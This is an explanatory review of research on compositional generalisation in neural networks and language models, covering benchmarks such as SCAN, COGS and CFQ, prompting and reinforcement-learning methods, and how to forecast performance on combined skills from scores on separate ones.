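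They also tested Lake and Baroni's explanation that "turn left" had been much easier than "jump" because the model had practice with the action LTURN. If so, "jump" should become easy when its action is also familiar. The researchers changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout the data, and a Transformer scored close to 100%. Lake and Baroni had therefore been right about the cause of this difference, although their general conclusion was too pessimistic.

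Adding verbs does not always work. In one version, 10% of the verbs had 500 example commands each, 30% had ten, and the rest had one. Networks trained on this version did badly, so most of the added verbs have to appear in several different commands. Larger networks also did worse than smaller ones when there were few verbs, although all sizes did nearly perfectly on the random split. When the researchers removed some of the verbs and nouns from COGS, accuracy fell, which may partly explain why COGS's new words had been easier than SCAN's.

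This arguably changes the question, because Lake and Baroni asked whether a network would learn the rule from the data they gave it, and with three verbs it still doesn't. Patel and colleagues accept that standard networks tend to generalise less than networks designed for such tasks. But their result is good evidence against the conclusion that standard networks cannot do this at all, since they used the same kind of network, test and single example of "jump" as before.

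### Meta-learning

Lake and Baroni later trained a standard Transformer to do what their first networks could not. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, 2023). The network trains on a long series of tiny languages, rather than the single language of ordinary training, so it gets practice in working out new ones.

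Each tiny language is called an *episode*. A program generates a grammar with four words that stand for symbols and three that act on the words around them. The network receives 14 worked examples and must produce the answer to a new instruction. In one language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the preceding word three times, so "dax fep" is RED RED RED. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

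In the next episode, "dax" may mean "blue" or "repeat". Memorising its last meaning doesn't help, so the network can only improve by getting better at inferring meanings from the examples and combining them. The network had about 1.4 million adjustable numbers and trained on 100,000 episodes. The researchers then froze its connections and tested it on a grammar that had not occurred in training.

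Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people recruited online, who answered 80.7% of the new instructions correctly. When the researchers sampled the network's answers in proportion to their probabilities, 82.4% were correct. They had partly built in this close match by making about a fifth of the target answers in training wrong on purpose, in ways typical of people. The more interesting result is that the network's accuracy was lower on roughly the same instructions as people's, with a correlation of 0.79, though there were only ten instructions. When the researchers instead took the network's most probable answer each time, the best of ten training runs got everything right, and the average was 93%, according to the supplement. The same kind of Transformer, trained on the 14 examples alone, got nothing right in any of its ten runs.

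The episodes for SCAN and COGS used shuffled word meanings, so "walk" might mean JUMP in one episode and LOOK in the next.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.0% | 99.94% |
| COGS, familiar structures | 93.9% | 99.1% |

Loula and colleagues' recurrent network did much worse on "around right" than on "opposite right". In the column for ordinary training, the order is reversed for this Transformer. A forecaster who used one network's results to predict which combinations the other would fail on would have got the order backwards.

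One objection is that the training taught the network the skill being tested, since it had practised inferring and combining word meanings 100,000 times before the test. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted systematicity to follow from the structure of the mind, but here it came from the training exercises. When Lake and Baroni trained the same architecture only to copy answers from the examples, it predicted people's responses far worse. They agree that systematicity in their experiments is not a property of the architecture, and that the network handles a new episode only if it resembles the training episodes.

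The meta-trained network got everything wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three kinds of COGS test with new sentence structures, which shuffling words does not practise. But it didn't just memorise the rules it had practised. Three versions of the network were more than 99% accurate in applying 26 rules that had never occurred in training, although these rules came from the same generator as the practised ones.

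Lake and Baroni add that children also practise combining words over many years. It is hard to see why practice should disqualify a network if it doesn't disqualify people. But the objection about practice does limit what one can forecast from the result. A forecaster would expect success on more languages of this type, but would have little reason to expect it on longer sentences.

### One piece at a time

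Large language models made it possible to raise the scores without training on the task. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave SCAN commands to code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In *least-to-most prompting*, the model first splits a command into shorter ones, guided by eight examples. It then translates these from the simplest to the most complex, guided by 14 worked translations and its own earlier answers.

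Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model splits this into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The translation then goes as follows:

1. "Look right" is RTURN LOOK.
2. "Look around right" is (RTURN LOOK) × 4.
3. "Look around right thrice" is (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3.
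4. "Walk twice" is WALK × 2.
5. The whole command is (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3 + WALK × 2.

A separate program writes out the multiplications, which gives 26 actions. None of the 14 worked translations has more than eight.

On the length split, code-davinci-002 got 99.7% right this way. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model sees the same worked translations but must translate the whole command at once, it got 16.2%. With examples that gave only the answers, it got 16.7%. Anyone who had tried only the last two methods could easily have concluded that the model was unable to handle long commands.

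The model made 13 errors. In seven it treated "after" as "and", and in six it got "twice" or "thrice" wrong after "around". For example, it correctly translated "run around right" as four turn-and-run pairs, but translated "run around right thrice" as nine pairs instead of twelve. It never split a command incorrectly.

But the full prompts, which Zhou and colleagues print in an appendix, suggest that the people who wrote them did most of the splitting. One of the eight examples is "look around right thrice and walk", along with the complete list of its pieces, so the model had very little to work out for the command above. The researchers also chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, in effect supplying the grammar through examples. The same prompts worked just as well on SCAN's other splits, but they contain "jump left" and "jump around right", so the result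 for "jump" is no longer a test of a word known only in isolation.

The model's own ability also mattered, since two other GPT-3 models given the same prompts got only 61% and 76%, and the weaker one often split commands incorrectly. Still, Zhou and colleagues credit the results on SCAN to how easily its commands can be split. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy only from about 61% to 62%, though the model could solve nearly all of the remaining problems once a person had broken them down. A prompt that teaches a model to break down such problems also doesn't help it with a question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Breaking a problem into parts is often the difficult step, and on SCAN the researchers had largely done it in advance.

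CFQ and COGS needed more elaborate help. A phrase in CFQ can have different translations in different questions. For example, "art director" becomes a statement about who directed a film in one question and about somebody's profession in another, so the model can't translate the phrase in isolation. Drozdov and colleagues therefore had the model analyse each sentence's grammar in several steps, with examples for every step. A program then selected training examples that shared parts with the sentence, and the model translated a series of complete sentences of increasing complexity. Accuracy averaged 95% on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, compared with just under 91% for the best specialised networks, and was 99.2% on COGS.

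The COGS result includes three kinds of new sentence structure on which other networks had scored zero. Even if all of the errors fell on these three kinds, the system got at least about 94% of them right. But for deeply nested clauses, the researchers had written a prompt that removes the outermost clause, and they applied it repeatedly until none was left. They also picked 89 of the COGS examples by hand to cover the different types of verb, and they used a simpler notation without the numbered positions that had caused trouble before. Drozdov and colleagues show what a language model can do as part of a system that people have designed around the task. Forecasters have to specify whether they mean such a system or the model alone.

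### Words the model already knew

These scores may also be too high because of what language models learn in pretraining. COGS can keep "hedgehog" out of object position in its own training data, but a language model has already read about people who saw, fed or liked hedgehogs. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, tested the effect of this exposure on T5, a language model from Google. They replaced the restricted words in COGS with made-up strings of letters, or with new symbols with untrained embeddings. Accuracy fell in both cases, and fell further with the new symbols. They concluded that earlier results had overestimated how well pretrained models recombine words.

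This is a fair criticism of the lexical tests, although tests with new symbols may understate a model's ability to recombine what it has learned. Patel and colleagues' experiments suggest that a network can learn a rule and still fail to apply it to a word whose embedding is in the wrong place. A model could therefore fail with a brand-new symbol even if it is good at recombining familiar words. Familiar vocabulary also can't explain code-davinci-002's rise from 16% to 99.7% on SCAN, because the words were equally familiar under every prompting method.

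Lake and Baroni's invented language avoids the problem because little has been written about phrases like "dax kiki lug". In 2023, they gave their test to GPT-4, which got 58% right when they sorted the examples from short to long and asked all ten questions at once. It scored 39% when they asked the questions separately, and 14% when they put the examples and questions in random order. Even its best score was well below the 80.7% that people achieved. The gap between 58% and 14% for one model on one task also shows that it would have been unsafe to generalise from any single way of asking. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so none of these figures describes current models.

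### A bet about pictures

The same dispute arose over programs that draw pictures from a description. In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that such programs would draw a particular list of combinations correctly by June 2025. They did, and Alexander declared victory in a post about AI mastering "image compositionality".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, agreed that Alexander had won but not that the programs had mastered anything. His main complaint, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, is that success on a few prompts doesn't establish a general ability. The prompts had also been public for years, so companies may have trained on them, deliberately or not. Marcus tried some new prompts on GPT-4o, the model Alexander had used. In one, he asked for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged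 dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed all four times. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel.

Marcus is right that the bet settled only the question it was about. But his own examples have a weakness, because he doesn't report whether GPT-4o could draw a one-armed person or a bicycle without wheels in a separate picture. The mistakes he lists for the first picture are all wrong numbers of parts, and he mentions no mix-up about who carries what. If the model also fails on the separate items, its failure on the whole scene is little evidence about its ability to combine them. Marcus might answer that giving a bear the right number of heads already requires combining parts into a whole, in which case the disagreement is partly about what counts as a component.

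Marcus also forecast that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limitations inherent in language models. Scoring that forecast requires a definition of "easy". Marcus found half a dozen counterexamples in less than an hour, which could serve as a standard.

### Claims that were too broad

Some researchers whose forecasts failed had blamed the architecture. Kim and Linzen suggested that higher accuracy on COGS, on both familiar and new structures, would require a network with a stronger built-in preference for structure. But training the same network for longer was enough for familiar structures. They may have been right about new structures, since even the meta-trained Transformer scored zero on those.

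Other forecasts held only for a particular training set. Most networks trained on three verbs fail to extract the rule, but similar networks trained on many verbs do extract it. Keysers and colleagues were more careful about CFQ. They had doubts about adding more data of the same kind and hopes for training on plain text, and both have held up well. The 95% result on CFQ came from a model that had been trained on an enormous amount of text and used only about 1% of CFQ's training questions.

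With language models, the mistake is to treat the result of one way of prompting as a fact about the model. The 16% result on SCAN can lead forecasters to underestimate a model, while the bet on pictures can lead them to overestimate one, because a model that draws a known list of scenes may still fail on a new scene.

A forecaster can guard against these problems by stating which network the forecast covers, what it is trained on, for how long, and how the task is presented. Lake and Baroni's original finding still holds when stated this way. When Bastings and colleagues trained a recurrent network without attention on SCAN's three other verbs, it still got 0% on "jump".

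## Which new combinations do language models still get wrong?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers still found many new combinations that language models got wrong. Most had more parts than the combinations the model was trained on, put the parts in an unfamiliar structure or order, or had to be solved without writing out intermediate steps. For models that researchers trained themselves, the evidence is strongest on written steps and the number of parts, and less settled on structure and order. The evidence is much weaker for frontier models (the most capable at a given time) because outsiders can't inspect their training data and so can't be sure that a test combination is new, as *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) points out. Scores for frontier models also go out of date within months.

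### The old benchmarks with newer models

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) further trained two pretrained language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, on SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery. In GeoQuery, the model has to translate questions about geography, such as "What states border Texas?", into database queries.

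They compared two training methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce the correct answer piece by piece. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, here eight per question, and training makes the better ones more likely. How strongly training favours an answer depends on its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of all eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

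Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of the eight answers are right. The right answers then have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that question.

Reinforcement learning alone was unstable, so Fu and Liu started it from a model that already had some supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers. The reward used for these results gave partial credit for the right parts and the right arrangement, but an all-or-nothing reward produced similar results.

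| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.1 | 73.7 | 77.9 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 46.2 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 81.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 |

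Reinforcement learning did better than supervised training on every test, but by less than six points except for Llama on SCAN's length split. When Fu and Liu drew many answers per question and counted a question as solved if any answer was right, the two methods did about equally well. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the models more likely to give right answers they could already produce. When the supervised models were wrong, they often repeated arrangements that were common in their training data.

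Long commands are still the hardest part of SCAN for these models. Their scores on the length split were close to those of Lake and Baroni's best recurrent networks, and they did worse than those networks on "turn left". Greater size and pretraining evidently don't solve the problem by themselves. Least-to-most prompting solved the length split almost completely, but people supplied much of the breakdown of commands into simpler parts.

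Fu and Liu can be sure of what they withheld only in the last stage of training, because both models had already been trained on a great deal of text, possibly including SCAN. Earlier exposure to the test material would have raised the scores, so it can't explain the failures, but it does make the successes on COGS and CFQ harder to interpret. As with earlier networks, the models could also have a high average on COGS and still fail completely on new sentence structures.

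### With and without written steps

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, avoided the leakage problem by training small Transformers from scratch. Their models apply a series of functions to a string of six letters. *Direct models* learn to write only the final result, while *step-by-step models* also learn to write the result after each function.

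The cleanest version uses six functions, each a random table that replaces letters with other letters. If the first table turns *a* into *q* and the second turns *q* into *m*, applying both turns *a* into *m*. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the possible sequences of functions and tested them on the rest. Direct models got 0% right for sequences of every length from two to six, while step-by-step models got nearly everything right.

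Direct models did much better with other functions, such as sorting the letters of a string or keeping only its vowels. Pruthi and colleagues trace this to *composition equivalence*, where two different sequences of functions do the same thing. For example, keeping the vowels of "banana" gives "aaa", whose most frequent letter is "a". Finding the most frequent letter first and then keeping the vowels also gives "a". A model that has practised one order can therefore often get the other right without combining anything.

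Direct models got 4% right when no test sequence had an equivalent in the training data, and 70% right when all of them did. The check for equivalents was strict, since two sequences counted as equivalent if their results matched on as little as 1% of inputs. With a cut-off of 95%, direct models got 84% of the supposedly new sequences right, because some had partial equivalents in the training data.

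A forecaster's list of held-out combinations can mislead in the same way, because two items may differ only in the order of their skills and still require the same behaviour. Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a combination as new only if its overall effect differs from that of every combination in the training data.

The result is solid for small models, since it held over five runs and for larger versions of the same network. Gemma 3, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, depended on equivalents in the same way. Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that do the same job as those in the test, but hardly at all otherwise. The programs differed in other ways too, so the researchers don't claim that equivalence is the only cause. Many current models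 write out their reasoning before they answer, and the zeros for models that answer directly are weak evidence of how those models would do.

### Order and position

Written steps did not solve everything. Step-by-step models also did worse when functions appeared in different positions in training and in the test, for instance when a function never came first in training. Pruthi and colleagues measure this shift separately for each position in the sequence and then take the average:

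shift at one position = Σᵢ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of test sequences that have function i in that position, and qᵢ is the share of training sequences that do. If the shares are equal, the shift is 0. If there are only two functions and one comes first in 90% of training sequences but 10% of test sequences, the shift at the first position is about 1.76.

For both kinds of model, accuracy fell steadily as the average shift grew. As with compound divergence, a forecaster can calculate the shift from the data alone. But the relationship comes from small networks on artificial tasks, and it may differ for large language models.

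Models also had trouble when the number of functions changed. Those trained on sequences of one length did well only on sequences of similar length, even with written steps. The researchers had filled empty places with a function that does nothing to keep all inputs equally long, so changing the number of functions also changed what usually stood in each place. They mainly blame this change in positions, so a model's failure on longer sequences may be partly due to the unfamiliar order of the functions.

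### Longer problems and new patterns

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a number game called Countdown to separate the number of parts from their arrangement. The model gets a few numbers and must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. With 2, 2, 3 and 4, it can reach 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the solution's pattern, A × B × C + D.

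The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved 94% to 98% of new four-number puzzles, 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles. They would have solved fewer with only one attempt per puzzle. The models had clearly learnt something that carried over to longer puzzles, but it became less reliable with each added number.

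Park and colleagues tested new patterns at a familiar length by leaving A ÷ B + C and every four-number pattern built from it out of the training data. Before training, the smallest model could write these patterns but rarely did for puzzles that needed them. After training on the other patterns, it used them correctly, first the three-number pattern and later the four-number ones, so a pattern's absence from the training data was not an obstacle in itself.

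The structure of the pattern did matter. Here are three ways to reach 24:

- 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 has two equal halves.
- (5 × 9 + 3) ÷ 2 has the complicated part first.
- 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) has the complicated part last.

For four-number patterns that end in a division, the smallest model's solutions were right 88% of the time when the halves were equal, 77% when the complicated part came first, and 61% when it came last. Park and colleagues attribute the 61% to the need to plan ahead, since the model has to write "8 ÷" before working out the bracket. The largest model's figures were 91%, 83% and 80%, a much smaller gap. With subtraction in place of division, the largest model did slightly better when the complicated part came last than when it came first. Equal halves were easiest at every size, so that finding is more secure than the one about planning ahead.

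A forecaster also needs to know how the evaluator generates the puzzles. The usual method is to pick random numbers and operations and keep the puzzles whose targets are whole numbers from 1 to 99. This can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one, and each multiplication or division is about a tenth as likely to pass the filter as an addition or subtraction. An average over such puzzles therefore mostly measures how well a model adds and subtracts. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the pattern first and then finding numbers to fit it.

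### Practising skills separately

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that has practised each skill until it is good at it can also combine them. The skills are operations on data structures such as lists. For example, inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete the item at position 0, giving [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3].

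A copy of Qwen3-4B that was trained with reinforcement learning on single operations often improved on those, but little or not at all on combined tasks. A second copy, trained the same way and for the same number of steps on combined tasks, improved on combined tasks and did about as well as the first on single operations. Two models from other developers showed the same asymmetry when insertions and deletions alternated.

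The gap was largest on a branching task, which required the model to compute results for different parts of a list and then merge them. Every version of the model was nearly perfect at the single steps. But as the lists grew longer, the accuracy of the copy trained on single steps soon dropped to almost zero on the whole task. The copy trained on whole tasks did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply. He et al. attribute the difficulty to the need to retrieve earlier results from separate branches. That is plausible, but the branching task differs from the others in more than its structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of branching.

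*OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both.

Other researchers are more optimistic. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning can teach a language model new skills by composing old ones. In their task, the model predicts the result of transforming a string. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* likewise credits reinforcement learning with better performance on unfamiliar recombinations of familiar steps.

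*Select and Improve* (2026) describes its result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' claim. The model had to solve chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning improved its performance on harder chains of three to five problems if its supervised training had included chains of two, but gave no improvement otherwise, even though the model still had the separate skills.

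The formula for the advantage suggests a possible reason these studies disagree, though this is only a conjecture. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a combination only if at least one sampled answer earns a better reward than the others, so a model must already get a chain right occasionally in order to improve at it. If this is correct, a forecaster should find out whether the model ever succeeded at similar combinations before reinforcement learning began, as well as how it scored on each skill.

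### Frontier models on grid puzzles

Evaluators can't control what frontier models were trained on, but they can invent rules unlikely to appear in any text. In *Compositional-ARC* (2025), Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues did this with coloured shapes on a 10 × 10 grid. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects move down by one cell, green objects flip horizontally, and objects that share the grid with a certain grey object grow upwards, so a green L-shaped object both moves and flips. The model gets 12 worked examples, which show each rule alone and each pair of rules, and then has to apply all three at once.

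GPT-4o solved 1.0% of these puzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 2.7%, and o3-mini on its low reasoning setting solved 0.5%. When the examples showed all three rules combined, the same models scored 22%, 30% and 64%. So o3-mini could often copy a combination it had seen, but it almost never combined the separate rules itself. In over 30% of its errors, it applied just one of the three rules.

A tiny network that Mondorf and colleagues trained with Lake and Baroni's meta-learning method averaged 87% over four versions of the test, so the puzzles are solvable. The network scored 21% without the examples of pairs and 75% without the examples of single rules, which shows that it relied mainly on the pairs.

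Such tests are hard to interpret partly because the model has to work out the rules before it can combine them. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, found that language models are poor at inferring even very simple made-up languages from examples, and did worse than a program that just looks up which symbols usually follow one another. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) adds that the model must also recognise which skill belongs to which step. A low score on new combinations could therefore come from trouble inferring the rules, matching skills to steps, or combining them.

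The *COGITAO* benchmark (2026), by Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, partly avoids this by naming the operations. It has 28 of them, such as moving an object up or rotating it by 90 degrees. Small networks trained from scratch solved up to 81% of new grids that used familiar combinations, but at most 0.1% of those with new combinations of two operations. For frontier models, the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt and asked 50 questions of each kind. These are the numbers of correct answers with the operations named:

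| Question | Gemini 3 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Combination shown in the examples | 39 | 19 |
| New combination of the same length | 14 | 4 |
| New, longer combination | 24 | 6 |
| Same task with more objects | 33 | 13 |

The drop from 39 to 14 is too large to be chance, and Gemini 3 Pro coped much better with extra objects than with new combinations. But it did better on longer new combinations than on shorter ones, which would be surprising if the number of parts were the main problem. The operations in the longer ones may have been easier, or the result may be partly luck, because each model saw each prompt only once. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues conclude that the test shows a fundamental gap in how current models reason, which is a strong claim to base on 50 questions of each kind.

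The history of ARC-AGI-2 is a good reason not to treat a low score as a lasting limit of language models. It is another set of grid puzzles, built partly to test whether a system can combine rules. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025. In July 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified a score of 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have also replaced all the frontier models in the two grid studies above, so those scores describe the models of 2024 and 2025, not today's. We can't tell from ARC-AGI-2 scores how current models would do on those tests, because only part of ARC-AGI-2 concerns combining rules.

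### Software that divides the work

A model's success on a long task also depends on its *harness*, the software that gives it tools, splits up its work and routes the parts. In many harnesses, the model rereads a growing record of everything it has done. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue that this record eventually looks unlike anything in the model's training, even if every part of the task is familiar.

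They favour a harness called the Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long text outside the model's input. The model writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a separate call of a language model, and combines the answers. Each call receives something short and familiar. For example, the program can classify thousands of questions by using the same procedure as for a few dozen and repeating it more often.

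The researchers trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, results on the long tasks closely tracked results on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. Training also carried over between subjects, as when a model trained to find texts written in a similar style got better at finding analogous mathematics problems.

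Simpler harnesses were enough for jobs that a short program could do entirely, such as tracing paths through a network. The recursive harness did best when each piece needed judgement. With one of the other harnesses, the model had learnt habits, such as writing out long lists by hand, that worked on short texts but failed on long ones.

This is good evidence that a model can handle a larger number of parts if the software keeps each step familiar, but it doesn't show that the model can handle a new structure, because the researchers chose pairs of tasks that divide in the same way. To forecast how such a system will do on a longer task, we would need to know whether the division it learnt still fits and whether it handles each piece reliably. Zhang and colleagues could check the pieces on a question-classification task, where accuracy was about as high on the long versions as on the short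 ones.

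## How much can be forecast from scores on the separate skills?

A forecaster can use scores on the separate skills to make a default forecast for any combination, and sometimes to set firm limits on the result. But language models have often done much worse on combinations than their separate scores implied, so a good forecast usually also needs results on some other combinations. These methods don't require access to the model's internals, so a mechanistic forecast is worth making only if it beats them.

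### Multiplying the scores

Suppose a model manages a metaphor in 90% of the texts that should contain one, and a red herring in 80%. If failures at one skill are independent of failures at the other, the model will manage both in

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

or 72% of texts that ask for both. In practice, failures may not be independent. A difficult topic could make both skills fail together, for example.

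Even then, the possible range is narrow. Out of 100 texts, 10 lack the metaphor and 20 lack the red herring. If the 10 are all among the 20, 80 texts have both. If no text lacks both, 30 texts lack one of the two and 70 have both. The joint rate must therefore lie between 70% and 80%. This assumes that the combination requires only that both skills succeed, and that each skill succeeds as often as it does alone.

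If the model manages both in only 40% of texts, one of these conditions must be false. The model may leave out the red herring when it also has to write a metaphor, or the combined task may require something extra, such as fitting both into one sentence. Either would be an interaction, but the 40% figure isn't enough to determine which kind.

For k skills with success rates p₁ to pₖ, the limits are:

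lower limit = max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1))

upper limit = the smallest of p₁ to pₖ

The limits on the joint success rate are tight only when there are few skills and the model is good at each of them. If a model scores 90% on each of five skills, its joint rate would be 59% if successes were independent, but it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. With ten such skills, the rate under independence is 35% and the possible range is 0% to 90%. Two skills at 50% each can have any joint rate from 0% to 50%, so a weak model's failure on a pair is poor evidence that the skills interact.

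Chance can also produce an apparent interaction. A model with a true success rate of 70% on a pair will get four or fewer successes in ten attempts about 5% of the time. An evaluator who tested 190 such pairs ten times each would find about nine that looked suspicious by chance alone.

### Multiplication during training

If a combination needs all of its parts, a model may seem to learn it suddenly even though it learns the parts gradually. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using small diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The researchers trained a model on four of the eight combinations and then asked it for the other four, including small blue triangles, which differed from every training picture in at least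 two properties.

The model got shape and size roughly right early on but kept drawing things in red, the most common colour in its training data. Because of these colour errors, it couldn't draw small blue triangles until about 40 passes through the data, when it learnt to do so quite suddenly.

Okawa and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple formula. If the model has a probability p of learning each of n abilities at every step, never forgets one, and learns them independently, then the probability that it has learnt all of them after t steps is

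P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, the probability for a single ability rises from 40% after 10 steps to 87% after 40 steps. For six abilities together, it rises from 0.4% to 44%. Someone who watched only the combined score would see almost no progress for a while and then rapid progress, which they could have forecast from the separate abilities.

The experiment doesn't establish that one can forecast a combined score by multiplying scores from separate tests, because the researchers defined accuracy as a product. Three small classifiers estimated the probabilities that a picture had the right shape, the right colour and the right size, and the researchers multiplied these to get the score. The estimates also came from the combined pictures, not from separate tasks. The result does explain why the combined score jumped.

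In another experiment, multiplying the scores on the separate skills would have given a wrong forecast. Okawa and colleagues chose four training combinations in which one value of a property occurred only with triangles. When they asked for that value with a circle, the model drew a triangle. Further training on some of the missing combinations did not fix this, and in some cases it made the model forget what it had learnt. The training data contained every part, but a forecaster could have spotted the problem by checking which parts always occurred together.

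### From two skills to six

Language models have mostly done worse on combinations of skills than multiplying their scores on the separate skills would predict. In the Skill-Mix writing test by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4's rate of full marks fell from 94% with two skills to 68% with three, 52% with four, 36% with five and 29% with six. If skills failed independently and at a constant rate, 94% on pairs would imply about 97% per skill, and therefore 91% on triples and 83% on sets of six.

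The success rates per skill that would produce these scores are 97%, 88%, 85%, 82% and 81% for sets of two to six skills. Each skill apparently became less reliable as the number of skills grew, and by far the largest drop was between pairs and triples. A forecaster who had seen the first three scores and expected further small drops would have come much closer than one who multiplied. Lack of space doesn't explain the decline, because the limit of k − 1 sentences allows more space per skill as sets grow, from half a sentence for pairs to five sixths for sets of six.

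The scores also depend heavily on the grader. The model wrote three texts for each combination, and the grader marked each text three times and took the majority verdict on every point. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat got full marks on 28% of pairs when GPT-4 graded its texts, and on 90% when it graded them itself. Yu and colleagues' manual checks favoured GPT-4, but human grading was not fully reliable either. Five researchers who graded some of the texts differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

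Small changes in the marking rules also had large effects. When the grader gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name, GPT-4's score on sets of five fell from 36% to 24%. A forecast of a Skill-Mix score should therefore name the grader and the marking rules.

### Equal on single skills, unequal on pairs

Two models can score almost the same on separate skills but very differently on pairs. Besides the copy of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat trained only on single skills, Zhao and colleagues trained copies on texts that combined two or three. GPT-4 wrote all the training texts, about 14,000 in total, and the researchers kept only those with full marks. The table shows how often each model earned full marks on literary and rhetorical skills.

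| Skills per training text | One skill | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 87 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One or two | 88 | 50 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| One, two or three | 89 | 51 | 24 | 8 | 3 |

A forecaster who had only the single-skill scores would have made nearly the same forecast for the copies in the second and third rows. Multiplying those scores gives 76% and 77% for pairs, but the copies actually scored 15% and 50%. Both copies had the same sentence limit, so it can't explain this difference.

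Multiplying the single-skill scores needs a correction here, because Skill-Mix counts the best of three attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a model that succeeds 87% of the time with three attempts succeeds about 49% of the time with one. Both skills have to appear in the same text, so if they are independent, the model should succeed 24% of the time with one attempt and 57% with three. For the copy that had also trained on pairs, the same calculation gives 59%, not far from the actual 50%. For the copy trained only on single skills, 57% is still far above the actual 15%, so the correction doesn't explain that result.

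The lower limit from the previous example also does not hold when a model gets three attempts. The model could produce the metaphor in one text and the red herring in another, and so pass both single tests without producing the two together. An evaluator who wants to use the limits should count single attempts.

Training on combinations of two and three skills also helped a little with combinations of four and five, which the model had never practised. On the full list of skills, the share of full marks rose from 1% to 15% for four skills and from 0% to 6% for five. GPT-4 had both written the training texts and graded the results, so it might have favoured texts that resembled its own. But the improvement was also clear when Claude 3 Opus did the grading, with the share for four skills rising from 8% to 26%.

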